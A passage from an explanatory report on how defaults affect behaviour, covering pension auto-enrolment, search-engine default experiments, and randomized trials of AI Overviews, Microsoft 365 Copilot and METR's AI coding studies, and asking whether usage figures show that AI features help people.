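| Paying 6% | 24% of employees | 49% of employees |

Most employees who contributed 3% under the first default would probably not have chosen that rate under the second. Staying at 3% was also costly, because employees had to contribute at least 6% to get the full match from their employer. But participation was almost the same under both defaults, so nobody could tell from enrolment alone which default served employees better.

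A default can reduce saving for some people. An employee who would have signed up at 8% but accepts a default of 3% is enrolled either way, but saves less than half as much under the default. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, seem to have found this at one company. A year after joining, automatically enrolled employees were clearly more likely to be in the plan, but their average contribution was only 0.6% of pay higher than that of employees who had joined under opt-in.

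The case that automatic enrolment helps people is still strong. Beshears and colleagues report that in a survey at a large American employer, 68% of employees said they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Many of these people intended to opt in and never got round to it. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) report similar behaviour in Afghanistan, where they randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% employer match. They attribute this mostly to people favouring the present over the future and to the mental effort of comparing savings plans.

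### What is left after job changes

High participation leads to a larger pension only if people keep contributing and leave the money in the account. Choi and colleagues checked this at nine American companies that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. To remove the effects of the stock market, they assumed all investments earned 5% a year, then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced each person's savings.

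Beshears and colleagues show how the estimated effect of automatic enrolment shrinks as the calculation becomes more realistic, using the four companies that introduced it alone:

| What the calculation includes | Extra saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, assumed to continue | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Employer payments that people lose by leaving early | 1.5% |
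| Money that people withdraw when they leave | 0.6% |

The first drop happens because many employees who have to sign up eventually do so, while some automatically enrolled employees stay at a low default rate. The second happens because some companies let employees keep the matching payments only after several years, and many people leave sooner. The largest drop comes from withdrawals. Across the companies, people cashed out 42% of their account balances when they changed jobs. Very small accounts almost always disappeared, because employers could close any account below $1,000 without the employee's consent.

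Automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate every year unless the employee objects, had an even smaller long-run effect. Choi and colleagues estimated it at 0.2% of pay in the December 2024 version of *Smaller than We Thought?* and at 0.3% in the abstract of an earlier version. In a sample of 21 companies, only 43% of employees went through with the first increase, and 29% with the third. Previous research had suggested that about 85% of employees accept escalation when it is the default, but most of the data ended before the first increase was due, so they showed only that people had not opted out in advance.

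These figures come from a small number of companies, and the long-run estimates assume that people behave the same way in every later job. Vanguard, a large American pension administrator, reports acceptance rates of around 60% for escalation in its own plans. Using those rates raised the overall estimate for companies with escalation by only 0.4% of pay. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell concludes that the automatic features still help and do little harm, but that the gains are much smaller than researchers had thought.

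Lower pension savings do not always leave people worse off. Beshears and colleagues point out that someone who has just lost their job may need the money more now than at 70. The researchers also studied how automatic enrolment affected debt and credit in Britain, where the government randomly assigned small employers the date by which they had to start it. This let them compare similar workers with and without automatic enrolment. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to people's pensions and £7 to their unsecured debt, which offset about a fifth of the extra saving. But credit scores rose slightly and fewer people defaulted on loans. A pension provider would not have seen the changes in debt or credit scores in its own accounts.

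### The cost of leaving and the best default

People might be slow to leave a pension default because the switching cost is large or because they lose little by waiting. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) argues that they lose less by waiting than it appears. Using data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel, he found that the extra saving from automatic enrolment was large after 12 months but modest after 36. His model explains this with a switching cost of about $250.

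Earlier estimates of the cost of enrolling ran to thousands of dollars. In the 2019 working paper, Choukhmane explains that researchers had assumed employees who did not join lost the tax advantages and matching payments for good. If employees can catch up by saving more later, they lose much less by waiting a year, so a smaller enrolment cost is enough to explain why they wait.

The $250 may include the effort of paying attention and working out the best choice, as well as the time it takes to fill in a form. The model in the previous section separated that effort into inattention and switching cost. The figure also depends on the rules of pension plans, so there is no reason to expect a similar one for an AI assistant that people can turn off with a click.

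In the same working paper, Choukhmane tested whether automatic enrolment creates a lasting habit by comparing British workers who had moved to employers where they had to sign up for a pension. Those whose previous employer had been covered by the automatic enrolment rule were about 13 percentage points less likely to join than those whose previous employer had not. This counts against the idea that people who come to something through a default will go on to choose it for themselves. It doesn't mean that these workers disliked having a pension, since they may have felt that they already had enough savings.

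Even with good data on behaviour, economists cannot agree on the best default without deciding why people stay with it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) found in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* that almost any default contribution rate could be the best one, depending on the theory of behaviour and the view of welfare. The 2015 version lists several possible reasons for staying: opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (in which the default shifts people's idea of a reasonable rate).

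The best default could depend on why employees stay at 3%. If changing the rate takes real effort, a good default is one that few people want to change. But if employees keep putting off the change, a default that nobody likes might be better, because it pushes them to make a decision.

Bernheim and colleagues find fairly robust arguments for setting the default contribution at either the highest rate that the employer matches or, more surprisingly, zero. Choukhmane finds a similar split, in which the best default depends on the government's priorities even though the participation data are the same. In his model, opt-in is best if the government is no more patient than employees and has no special concern for people on low incomes, because tax advantages and matching payments already encourage a lot of saving. If the government is more patient, or cares more about low earners, the best default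 is close to the rate that earns the full match.

### When people have to choose

Active choice avoids some of these problems because nobody is enrolled or left out by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American employer that had required new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline and then switched to opt-in. Beshears and colleagues report that participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under active choice than under opt-in, which took two and a half years to reach the same level. This suggests that many employees who had not signed up would have chosen to save but were putting off the decision.

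Asking people directly worked less well for organ donation. In 2011, California changed its donor question to let people answer yes or no instead of only signing up. Steffel and colleagues cite a study that found consent fell by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to other states over the following months. People who left the question blank were not registered. Johnson and Goldstein report that when Virginia tried to make everyone choose, more than 24% would not state a preference.

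The difference may be that most employees already knew they wanted to save, while many drivers had not decided whether to donate their organs and did not want to decide while renewing a licence. A screen that asks people whether they want an AI assistant would be more informative if they had to answer and could say they had no preference. If a skipped question were recorded as a "no", people with no preference would be counted with those who had decided against the assistant.

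### What carries over to software

A company that turns on an assistant for all its customers can raise its user count as quickly as an opt-out law adds people to a donor register. Any benefit depends on what happens after enrolment, as it does with organ donation and pensions.

An employer who looks only at usage of the assistant could also miss what people stop doing. An employee might ask the assistant a question they would once have asked an experienced colleague, who would have given a better answer and mentioned a problem the employee hadn't thought of. The assistant's log would record a successful conversation. The employer would find the loss only by looking at how often people consult each other or how good their work is, much as researchers had to look at living donors and household debt.

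The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that people use deliberately. Someone can stay on a donor register for 50 years without thinking about it, and they never find out whether their registration led to a transplant. A person who sends an assistant several questions a day has to act each time and can judge at least some of the answers immediately.

Some defaults help people who would never have acted, such as employees who always meant to join a pension. The British pension data suggest a way to look for such people among an assistant's users. Researchers could follow employees who had an assistant by default in one job and moved to another where they had to request it. Previously enrolled workers were less likely to join the next pension plan, perhaps because they already had savings. An assistant leaves users with much less when they change jobs, so if they did not request one, it would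 be harder to explain that by saying they already had enough.

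## Software defaults: experiments on search engines

Almost every web browser comes with a default search engine. Chrome uses Google, and Microsoft's Edge uses Microsoft's Bing. Anyone can change the setting in about a minute, yet Google has about 90% of the world market. Google credits the quality of its results, while its critics credit defaults. The same disagreement arises over AI usage figures, but with search engines, researchers have changed people's defaults and recorded which search engine they used afterwards.

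### An experiment with real searches

The fullest test is *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop computer from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept the extension to the end and clearly had one main search engine, which was Google for 96% of them. The researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

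| Group | People | What the researchers asked them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Read about changing their bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search |
| Active choice | 149 | Say which search engine they wanted as their default, then set it with step-by-step guidance |
| Default change | 136 | Make Bing their default for two days in return for $10, with no instructions about what to do afterwards |
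| Switch bonus | 1,059 | Use Bing for two weeks in return for $1, $10 or $25, then make an active choice |

The participants were younger and better educated than American adults. Reweighting them to match computer users by age, income and education changed the main estimates only slightly, but it can't correct for other ways paid survey takers may be unusual, such as being good with computers or keen to earn $10. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

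### Asking people to choose

When the active-choice group had to pick a search engine, with the settings page open, only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Bing. Before the experiment, 56% of Google users had given their browser's default as one reason for using Google. That percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Google's usage was inertia.

This is good evidence for taking usage seriously. Nearly everyone in the group was using the default and wanted it when they stopped to think. The default had some influence on how they came to use Google, but it kept few of them using it against their wishes.

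When Bing's users had to make the same choice, 14% switched to Google. This group had only 32 people, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a larger share of Bing's users than of Google's were using their search engine only because it was the default.

After a European Commission ruling in 2018, Google introduced a choice screen in Europe that asks people setting up a new Android device to pick their search engine. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that changes to default settings reduced Google's market share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey. The paper attributes the difference to how many users each remedy targeted, how it was designed, and the local market.

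The European result fits the active-choice result, but it is weaker evidence about preferences than it appears, because market share includes searches by people who kept their old phone and never saw the screen. A small change in the total could come from a larger change among the people who did choose. The Russian and Turkish results also show that Google's users don't always pick Google again. Russia already had a popular domestic search engine, Yandex, and people may be more willing to leave a default when they know the alternative.

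### Trying the alternative

Most Google users in the experiment had little experience with Bing, so their active choice showed only which search engine they thought they preferred. The researchers used the switch-bonus group to see which one people preferred after using both.

Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched. When the payments ended and they had to choose again, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches among everyone offered the money, including those who declined, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had chosen freely with the same guidance, and the only difference was that many people in the bonus group had spent two weeks using Bing.

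Participants also rated the two search engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Among those who accepted the $10, the average rating rose from −1.43 before they tried Bing to about −0.90 afterwards. They still preferred Google on average, but by about a third less.

When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. If Bing was better than expected, people had been using Google partly because they underestimated Bing, and using Bing corrected that mistake. If people get used to whatever they have, long use of almost any tolerable default will look like a preference for it. Many participants gave both reasons, and the experiment can't separate them.

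### Changing the default

In the default-change group, 81% accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. After that they could switch back, and they had seen the settings page only two days earlier. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

In the exit survey, 38% of participants still using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort. A count of Bing's monthly active users would have included both groups, and in the first month it would also have included people who went back to Google on the third day.

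People can misjudge why they did something, so the other groups provide a useful check on these answers. At the end of the experiment, Bing's share was about 40% across the whole default-change group, compared with 22% across the switch-bonus group, whose members had made an active choice. This 18-point gap suggests that up to 45% of the remaining Bing use in the default-change group was unwanted. That estimate may be too high, because the two-day offer persuaded more people to try Bing, and some of them would have chosen to keep it.

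Among only the people who accepted each offer, the figures are 46% and 33%, which would make about 28% of the remaining use unwanted. That estimate is probably too low, because people willing to give up Google for two weeks were likely less attached to it than people willing to give it up for two days. If two days with Bing taught people about as much as two weeks did, between a quarter and a half of the remaining use came from people who would have left if asked to choose.

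The experiment also shows how Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers can go wrong. About 1% of searches in the control group went to Bing, against the default, and about 60% of searches in the default-change group went back to Google. The formula implies that about 1.6% of consistent choosers prefer Bing. That is close to the active-choice result, but far below Bing's 22% share after people had a chance to try it. The formula assumes that a default doesn't change what people prefer, but using Bing changed some people's preferences.

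### Making the results worse

If usage is a good measure of helpfulness, it should fall when a product gets worse. To test this, the researchers secretly degraded Bing for half of the $10 switch-bonus group. The extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results on each page, so the best match usually appeared near the bottom. The share of searches in which people clicked the top result fell from about 24% to 8%.

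People noticed the degradation. Trying normal Bing raised its overall rating by 0.54 points relative to Google, and reversing the results took away 0.37 points of that gain. But among people who had accepted the offer, Bing's share after the final choice was only 3.4 percentage points lower in the degraded group, with a standard error of 2.9.

That difference is not statistically significant, but quality could still affect use. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2. Only a third of the people who tried Bing kept it, so a fall of 9 points would mean that more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have stayed left because of the reversed results. The central estimate would mean losing about a tenth. A company with millions of users could detect a change that small, although it would still have to work out whether quality had caused it.

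Other measures of activity rose when people were probably getting less help. With the results reversed, people clicked on an advertisement in about 3.6% of searches, up from 1.7%. People also searched more when they moved to Bing. Those offered $10 to use the normal version of Bing made 12.7 searches a day beforehand, 16.2 during the two paid weeks and 12.0 afterwards. Allcott and colleagues suggest that they may have needed more searches to find the right result. This is doubtful, since the groups with reversed results increased their searching by no more than the others did. Curiosity about a new search engine might also explain the increase. Searches rose by more than a quarter during the trial, even though most people who had switched chose to go back afterwards.

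### Inattention and its cost

The researchers used these results to estimate a model much like the one introduced earlier. They estimated that 34% of people are permanently inattentive (interval: 20% to 41%) and that the switching cost is less than a cent per two-week period. In the earlier notation, *a* is about 0.66 and *c* is close to zero.

The experiment can separate inattention from switching costs because the two affect the groups differently. If changing the setting were a real burden, some Google users who preferred Bing would have switched once the guided active choice removed that burden. Almost nobody did, so the estimated switching cost is tiny. That leaves inattention as the main explanation for why people in the default-change group stayed with Bing when similar people who had to choose did not. The exit survey is less clear-cut, as some people said that switching back was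 too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues reject the idea that Google users ignored the default only when it hardly mattered to them, which would have meant that those who kept using it were losing little. If that were true, people with a strong preference for Google would have noticed that they were on Bing and switched back. The default-change group would then have ended up close to the switch-bonus group, but it did not. In Medicare drug plans, by contrast, Heiss and colleagues found that people were more likely to reconsider when their plan got worse, perhaps because a higher premium is harder to overlook than slightly worse search results.

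Heavy users may be more attentive. The estimated share of inattentive users was 17% among people who searched more than the median and 38% among those who searched less. But the first figure has a standard error of 18 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers estimated the dollar value of people's preferences from how many accepted each payment. During the two paid weeks, Bing's share was 31% for a $1 offer, 64% for $10 and 74% for $25. So many people were almost indifferent between the search engines, while others would not give up Google even for $25. The researchers then adjusted the mix of browsers to match the American desktop market and simulated several policies.

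| Simulated arrangement | Google's share | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 88.9% | n/a |
| Active choice in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

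If Bing became the default everywhere, its share would rise from 11% to 50%, and users would be worse off by an average of $73 a year. A usage report from Microsoft would show only the rise in share. Almost all the loss would fall on inattentive Chrome users, at roughly $250 a year each, because some of them strongly prefer Google but would never switch back.

The benefit to users can also change while usage stays nearly the same. When Chrome and Edge users both make an active choice of search engine, Google's share hardly changes, but users gain an average of $5.47 a year. A few Chrome users switch to Bing and a similar number of Edge users switch to Google, so both groups get the search engine they think is better. Nearly all the gain goes to the Edge users.

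The direction of the $73 loss is more reliable than its size. The researchers capped each person's preference at $25 per two weeks, the highest payment they had offered, and raising the cap to $50 increased the loss to $110. They also had to estimate a full year's loss from the payments people demanded for a two-week switch. Someone might want $10 for the nuisance of switching search engines for two weeks without losing $260 a year from using Bing permanently.

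The last row of the table is for a delayed choice screen. People start with Bing and learn what it is like, then have to choose a search engine, so inattention can't keep them there. Google's share falls by about 15 points, and users are about as well off as before, with only a tiny gain. With the higher cap, that gain becomes a loss of $0.18, which is still close to zero.

Bing's market share is 11%, 50% or 26% in these simulations, although the product and the people are the same. The 26% share is the best guide to how many people would want Bing, because in that simulation most people have tried both search engines and then chosen deliberately.

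### The case against Google

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally monopolised web search. According to the judgment, Google was spending $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) treats this spending as evidence that defaults change what an appreciable number of people use, since otherwise the payments would make little sense. About 70% to 80% of searches take place in browsers or apps where Google is the default.

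Geoffrey Manne, a critic of the ruling, makes the opposite argument in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*. Google has 80% of searches on Windows computers, where Edge is the default browser and Bing the default search engine. Manne believes people make the effort to use Google because they think it is the best.

Installing Chrome on a Windows computer takes more effort than leaving a setting alone, but people who install it may want the browser rather than Google, its default search engine. In the experiment's sample, 99% of Chrome users searched with Google, while 73% of the much smaller number of Edge users searched with Bing. Some people no doubt choose their browser for its search engine, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of the default. Google's share on Windows therefore includes both people who deliberately chose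 Google and people who got it as the default when they installed Chrome.

Google could rationally pay the $26 billion even if nearly all its present users would choose it when asked. Without the payments, a rival might become the default, and the simulation suggests that Google would then lose 39 points of market share. The size of the payments therefore shows that defaults are valuable, but not how many Google users would prefer another search engine.

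The judgment also drew on Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This resembles the result of reversing Bing's rankings, but revenue measures benefit even less directly than use does. People clicked on more advertisements when Bing's results were reversed, so a search engine could keep its revenue steady while helping people less, even if some of them searched elsewhere.

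The court announced its remedies in September 2025. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026), in *Competition by Design*, explain that Google may still pay for default positions, but only under one-year agreements, and must share some search data with competitors. They argue that these remedies do less to address Google's position as the default. Allcott and colleagues simulated data sharing and found almost no change in Google's market share, though they describe this part of their work as more speculative. One reason for the result is that people who never use Bing won't find out that it has improved.

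### From desktop search to AI assistants

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the researchers say that switching could be harder on phones. Kandula and colleagues have designed a 15-condition experiment that includes iPhones, where a small program can change the default automatically. One version of their choice screen leaves out Google. They have not yet published results.

Participants in the default-change group also knew more about the change than most people whose defaults change in a software update. They had agreed to it, made it themselves and learned where the setting was. When a company turns on an AI feature for everyone, some users won't know they can turn it off, so inattention could be more common than in the experiment.

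However, Google and Bing are similar products that people use in the same way. Someone who forgets to switch back types the same query into the same address bar, so Bing receives searches that the person would have made anyway. AI summaries above search results and assistants connected to a search box also benefit from an existing habit, but a separate chat window does not. The 46% rate of continued Bing use after two months is therefore a poor guide to how many people would keep using a chatbot installed on their computer by default.

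The comparison with search engines is closer when people already want an assistant and the default decides which one they get. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025), in *preset defaults*, expect companies to compete over such defaults for chatbots as they have for search engines. If a phone's power button opens one assistant, the user's requests will go to it even if the user would have preferred a rival. Its usage may then be good evidence that people want an assistant, but much weaker evidence that they want that particular one.

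## Experiments that switch AI features on or off

The search-engine experiment compared two similar products, so it can't show how much an AI feature adds to a product people already use. Researchers can measure that with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of people who go without the feature. They have done this with AI Overviews. In workplace trials, they have done roughly the reverse by giving an assistant to only some employees. Both designs let us compare how much people used a feature with what it changed for them.

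### Hiding AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the most direct test. In January 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific who searched mainly with Google and used Chrome as their only browser. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the space. For the other 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

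In the April 2026 draft, Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches, and hiding it raised clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per affected search. In the June revision, according to the trade publication PPC Land, summaries appeared on 41% of searches and reduced outside clicks by 39.8%. The table uses the June figures for clicks and the April figures for the number of searches.

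| Result | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per affected search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Affected searches with no outside click | 73% | 54% |
| Searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
| Ratings of satisfaction, information quality and ease, out of 5 | about 4 | about 4 |

When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if hiding the summaries caused the difference. The gap in the number of searches is not statistically significant, but the estimate is rough, with an interval from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. The ratings come from a survey at the end of the two weeks, in which over 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their searches or were not sure.

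People who kept the summaries saw one on about 40 of their 98 searches, so a monthly count of everyone who saw a summary would include nearly all of them. But people who lost the summaries rated Google just as highly, so in this case the count would be almost useless for judging whether the summaries helped.

People's behavior after seeing a summary is better evidence that it helped. They could still scroll down and click a link, but often they didn't, and the simplest explanation is that the summary had told them enough. People who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools reduced their clicks by 0.28 per affected search, compared with 0.15 for everyone else, as we would expect if people were relying on the summaries deliberately.

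But the summary's position may also have affected clicks. Hiding a summary at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Some people may have clicked less because the summary pushed the links out of view. However, Google decided where each summary went, and it may place them lower when people are looking for a particular website and would click a link anyway. Researchers would have to vary the position at random to separate these explanations.

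### What the unchanged ratings leave open

Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take visits away from websites without measurably improving people's experience of search. That is a fair description of the survey, but it doesn't show that the summaries have no benefit.

The summaries might save time. People whose summaries were hidden made about 7.6 more visits to outside websites from the affected searches over two weeks. If each visit took a minute, the summaries would have saved the other group 7.6 minutes, minus the time they spent reading them. People probably wouldn't change their rating of Google over a few minutes every two weeks, although that would add up to about three hours a year. Fewer clicks could therefore be a benefit even if ratings stay the same.

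The survey could also easily miss a large benefit on a few searches. Suppose summaries made one search in 20 better by two points and left the rest unchanged. If people's ratings reflected the average of all their searches, the average rating would rise by 0.1 points. With roughly 330 respondents in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin of error would be about 0.14 points either way, which is larger than the improvement.

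Nor can ratings, any more than usage, detect wrong answers that people never find out about.

The researchers designed the experiment mainly to measure clicks. Their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks and time spent on the search page among the main outcomes, and the survey as secondary. They calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, but gave no such figure for the survey. The April draft doesn't report time on the search page, which would test more directly whether summaries save time.

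The unchanged ratings are still some evidence, because anyone who depended on the summaries would probably have noticed when about 40 of them disappeared. Ratings can also respond to changes in search quality, as they did when Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's results, although those participants were comparing two search engines directly. Most likely, the summaries neither helped nor hurt the typical person much over two weeks.

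Before the experiment, Google had publicly given a more favourable account. PPC Land reports that Liz Reid, then Google's vice president of product for Search, described clicks from pages with AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks", with more intent to buy and longer visits. Google also rejected a Pew Research Center study that found fewer clicks when summaries appeared, saying that it used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches. The experiment is less open to that objection because it assigned people at random and recorded their own searches.

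In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen tested part of the claim about quality by comparing how often people returned to the results with the back button, how often they left a website within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. The experiment didn't measure purchases, so Google could still be right about those. In their summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside the AI summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

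The summaries seem to have replaced visits of ordinary length. If they had mainly replaced pointless visits, people without summaries would have left websites sooner on average, but they didn't. The summaries could have saved users a fair amount of reading, or caused them to miss details they would have found useful.

Ad clicks didn't change noticeably either, although that estimate is less precise. If the summaries don't reduce ad clicks, Google has little financial reason to remove them, whether or not they help users.

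### Sending every search to AI Mode

The change was much more obvious for the third group, whose searches all opened AI Mode. Everyone in it would count as a user, but they left the experiment far more often than the other groups did. Some removed the researchers' extension, which meant losing a bonus payment if they did it before the two weeks were over. Some installed a different extension that made Google show plain web results.

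Those who stayed gave much lower ratings than people using ordinary Google. In the revised results, their ratings were 1.14 points lower for satisfaction, 1.15 for perceived information quality and 0.87 for ease of finding information. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so the ratings would likely have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

People may still like AI Mode when they choose it. Someone might want it for a complicated question and ordinary search for their bank's website, but the participants got AI Mode for both, like people whose software has an AI feature they can't turn off.

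The dropouts suggest that usage figures can reveal a feature that makes searching much worse. People went to some trouble to escape the feature, and a company that tracked retention would have seen this. Retention is less likely to reveal a feature that makes searching slightly worse, because few people will bother to leave. The low ratings also show that the survey could detect a large change, so hiding AI Overviews probably did not make searching much worse.

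### Copilot licences assigned at random

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on 7,137 employees. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. The firms gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of the employees for six months and let them decide how to use it. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but let the researchers decide what results to report.

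Over 90% of the employees with a licence used Copilot at least once, but on average they used it in 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Microsoft could therefore have accurately reported either that 90% of employees had adopted Copilot or that 37% used it in a typical week.

Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. People's employer explained about 26% of the variation in their use, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12%. If people used Copilot according to how well it suited their work, we might expect those habits to matter more. Training and encouragement from managers could account for some of the difference between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

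The effects also differed between programs:

| Program | Copilot use compared with the other two | Average time before the trial | Effect of having a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (meetings) | Highest | 5.2 hours a week | No significant change |
| Outlook (email) | Middle | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less |
| Word (documents) | Lowest | 1.6 hours a week | No significant change |

Employees used Copilot most in Teams, but it saved them time in Outlook. A ranking based only on usage would have put Teams first. Copilot could still have made meetings easier without shortening them, for example by taking notes. Employees with a licence were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, perhaps because they could read a summary afterwards.

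The email result is fairly strong evidence of benefit because it comes from software logs rather than people's own estimates. Employees replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did not save time by answering fewer. They also gained 1.4 hours a week in uninterrupted blocks without email. But they did not complete significantly more documents, and the logs did not record the quality of their work or what else they did with the time.

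Dillon and colleagues also estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week on email, or 31%. This estimate assumes that the licences saved time only for those regular users, so it is too high if people who used Copilot less often also saved time. The 1.3-hour average doesn't depend on that assumption.

### A pilot in the British civil service

A government trial of the same product found high satisfaction but much less evidence about results. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers 1,000 licences that the department gave to staff from October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff.

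In an average week, 64% of licence holders used Copilot at least once, but a single email summary was enough to count someone as active for the week. Users averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so the weekly figure doesn't show that most licence holders relied on it.

The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Of these respondents, 72% were satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% did not answer the question. Staff who had received a licence at random were about as satisfied as volunteers, an encouraging sign that people can benefit from an assistant they did not ask for. However, only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff returned a usable diary, and those who never opened Copilot had less reason to fill one in.

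Diary respondents also reported small time savings on most tasks. To check such reports, evaluators watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst then scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot, out of 5 | Accuracy without, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
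| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

With so few people, one skilled or careless participant could change any row. The slide task still shows why neither usage nor speed is enough to measure benefit. People finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner with Copilot, but the slides were much less accurate, and someone would have had to spend time correcting them.

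The department found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity. It says that measuring productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on the question, so the effect is still largely unknown. Another British trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions, had more positive results. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction and 0.49 points higher on the perceived quality of their work. That trial did not assign licences at random or measure satisfaction beforehand, so the users may already have been happier at work.

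### Developers who won't work without AI

These trials tested Copilot as it was in 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. A series of trials by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

The first experiment took place between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of METR's paper, which describes 16 developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

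The 19% figure is now out of date, but the developers' mistake is still relevant because it shows that experienced people can keep using a tool that slows them down if they misjudge its effect.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result is statistically significant, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

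This is some of the strongest evidence that people use AI because it helps them. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, and some declined partly because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower rate probably also put people off, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. Still, giving up paid work is a far more deliberate choice than leaving a default in place. Their refusals don't show how much faster AI made them, since developers had been wrong about that before. One returning developer gave a different reason for hesitating: "I really like using AI!" Enjoying the work more is also a benefit, even if tasks take just as long.

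The refusals also show how holdouts can underestimate a tool's benefit. Once people depend on a tool, those who agree to go without it tend to be the ones who need it least. Agarwal and Sen largely avoided this problem because their participants didn't know that the extension might hide AI summaries.

Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Opus 4.6 was much newer than the models in the 2025 trial.

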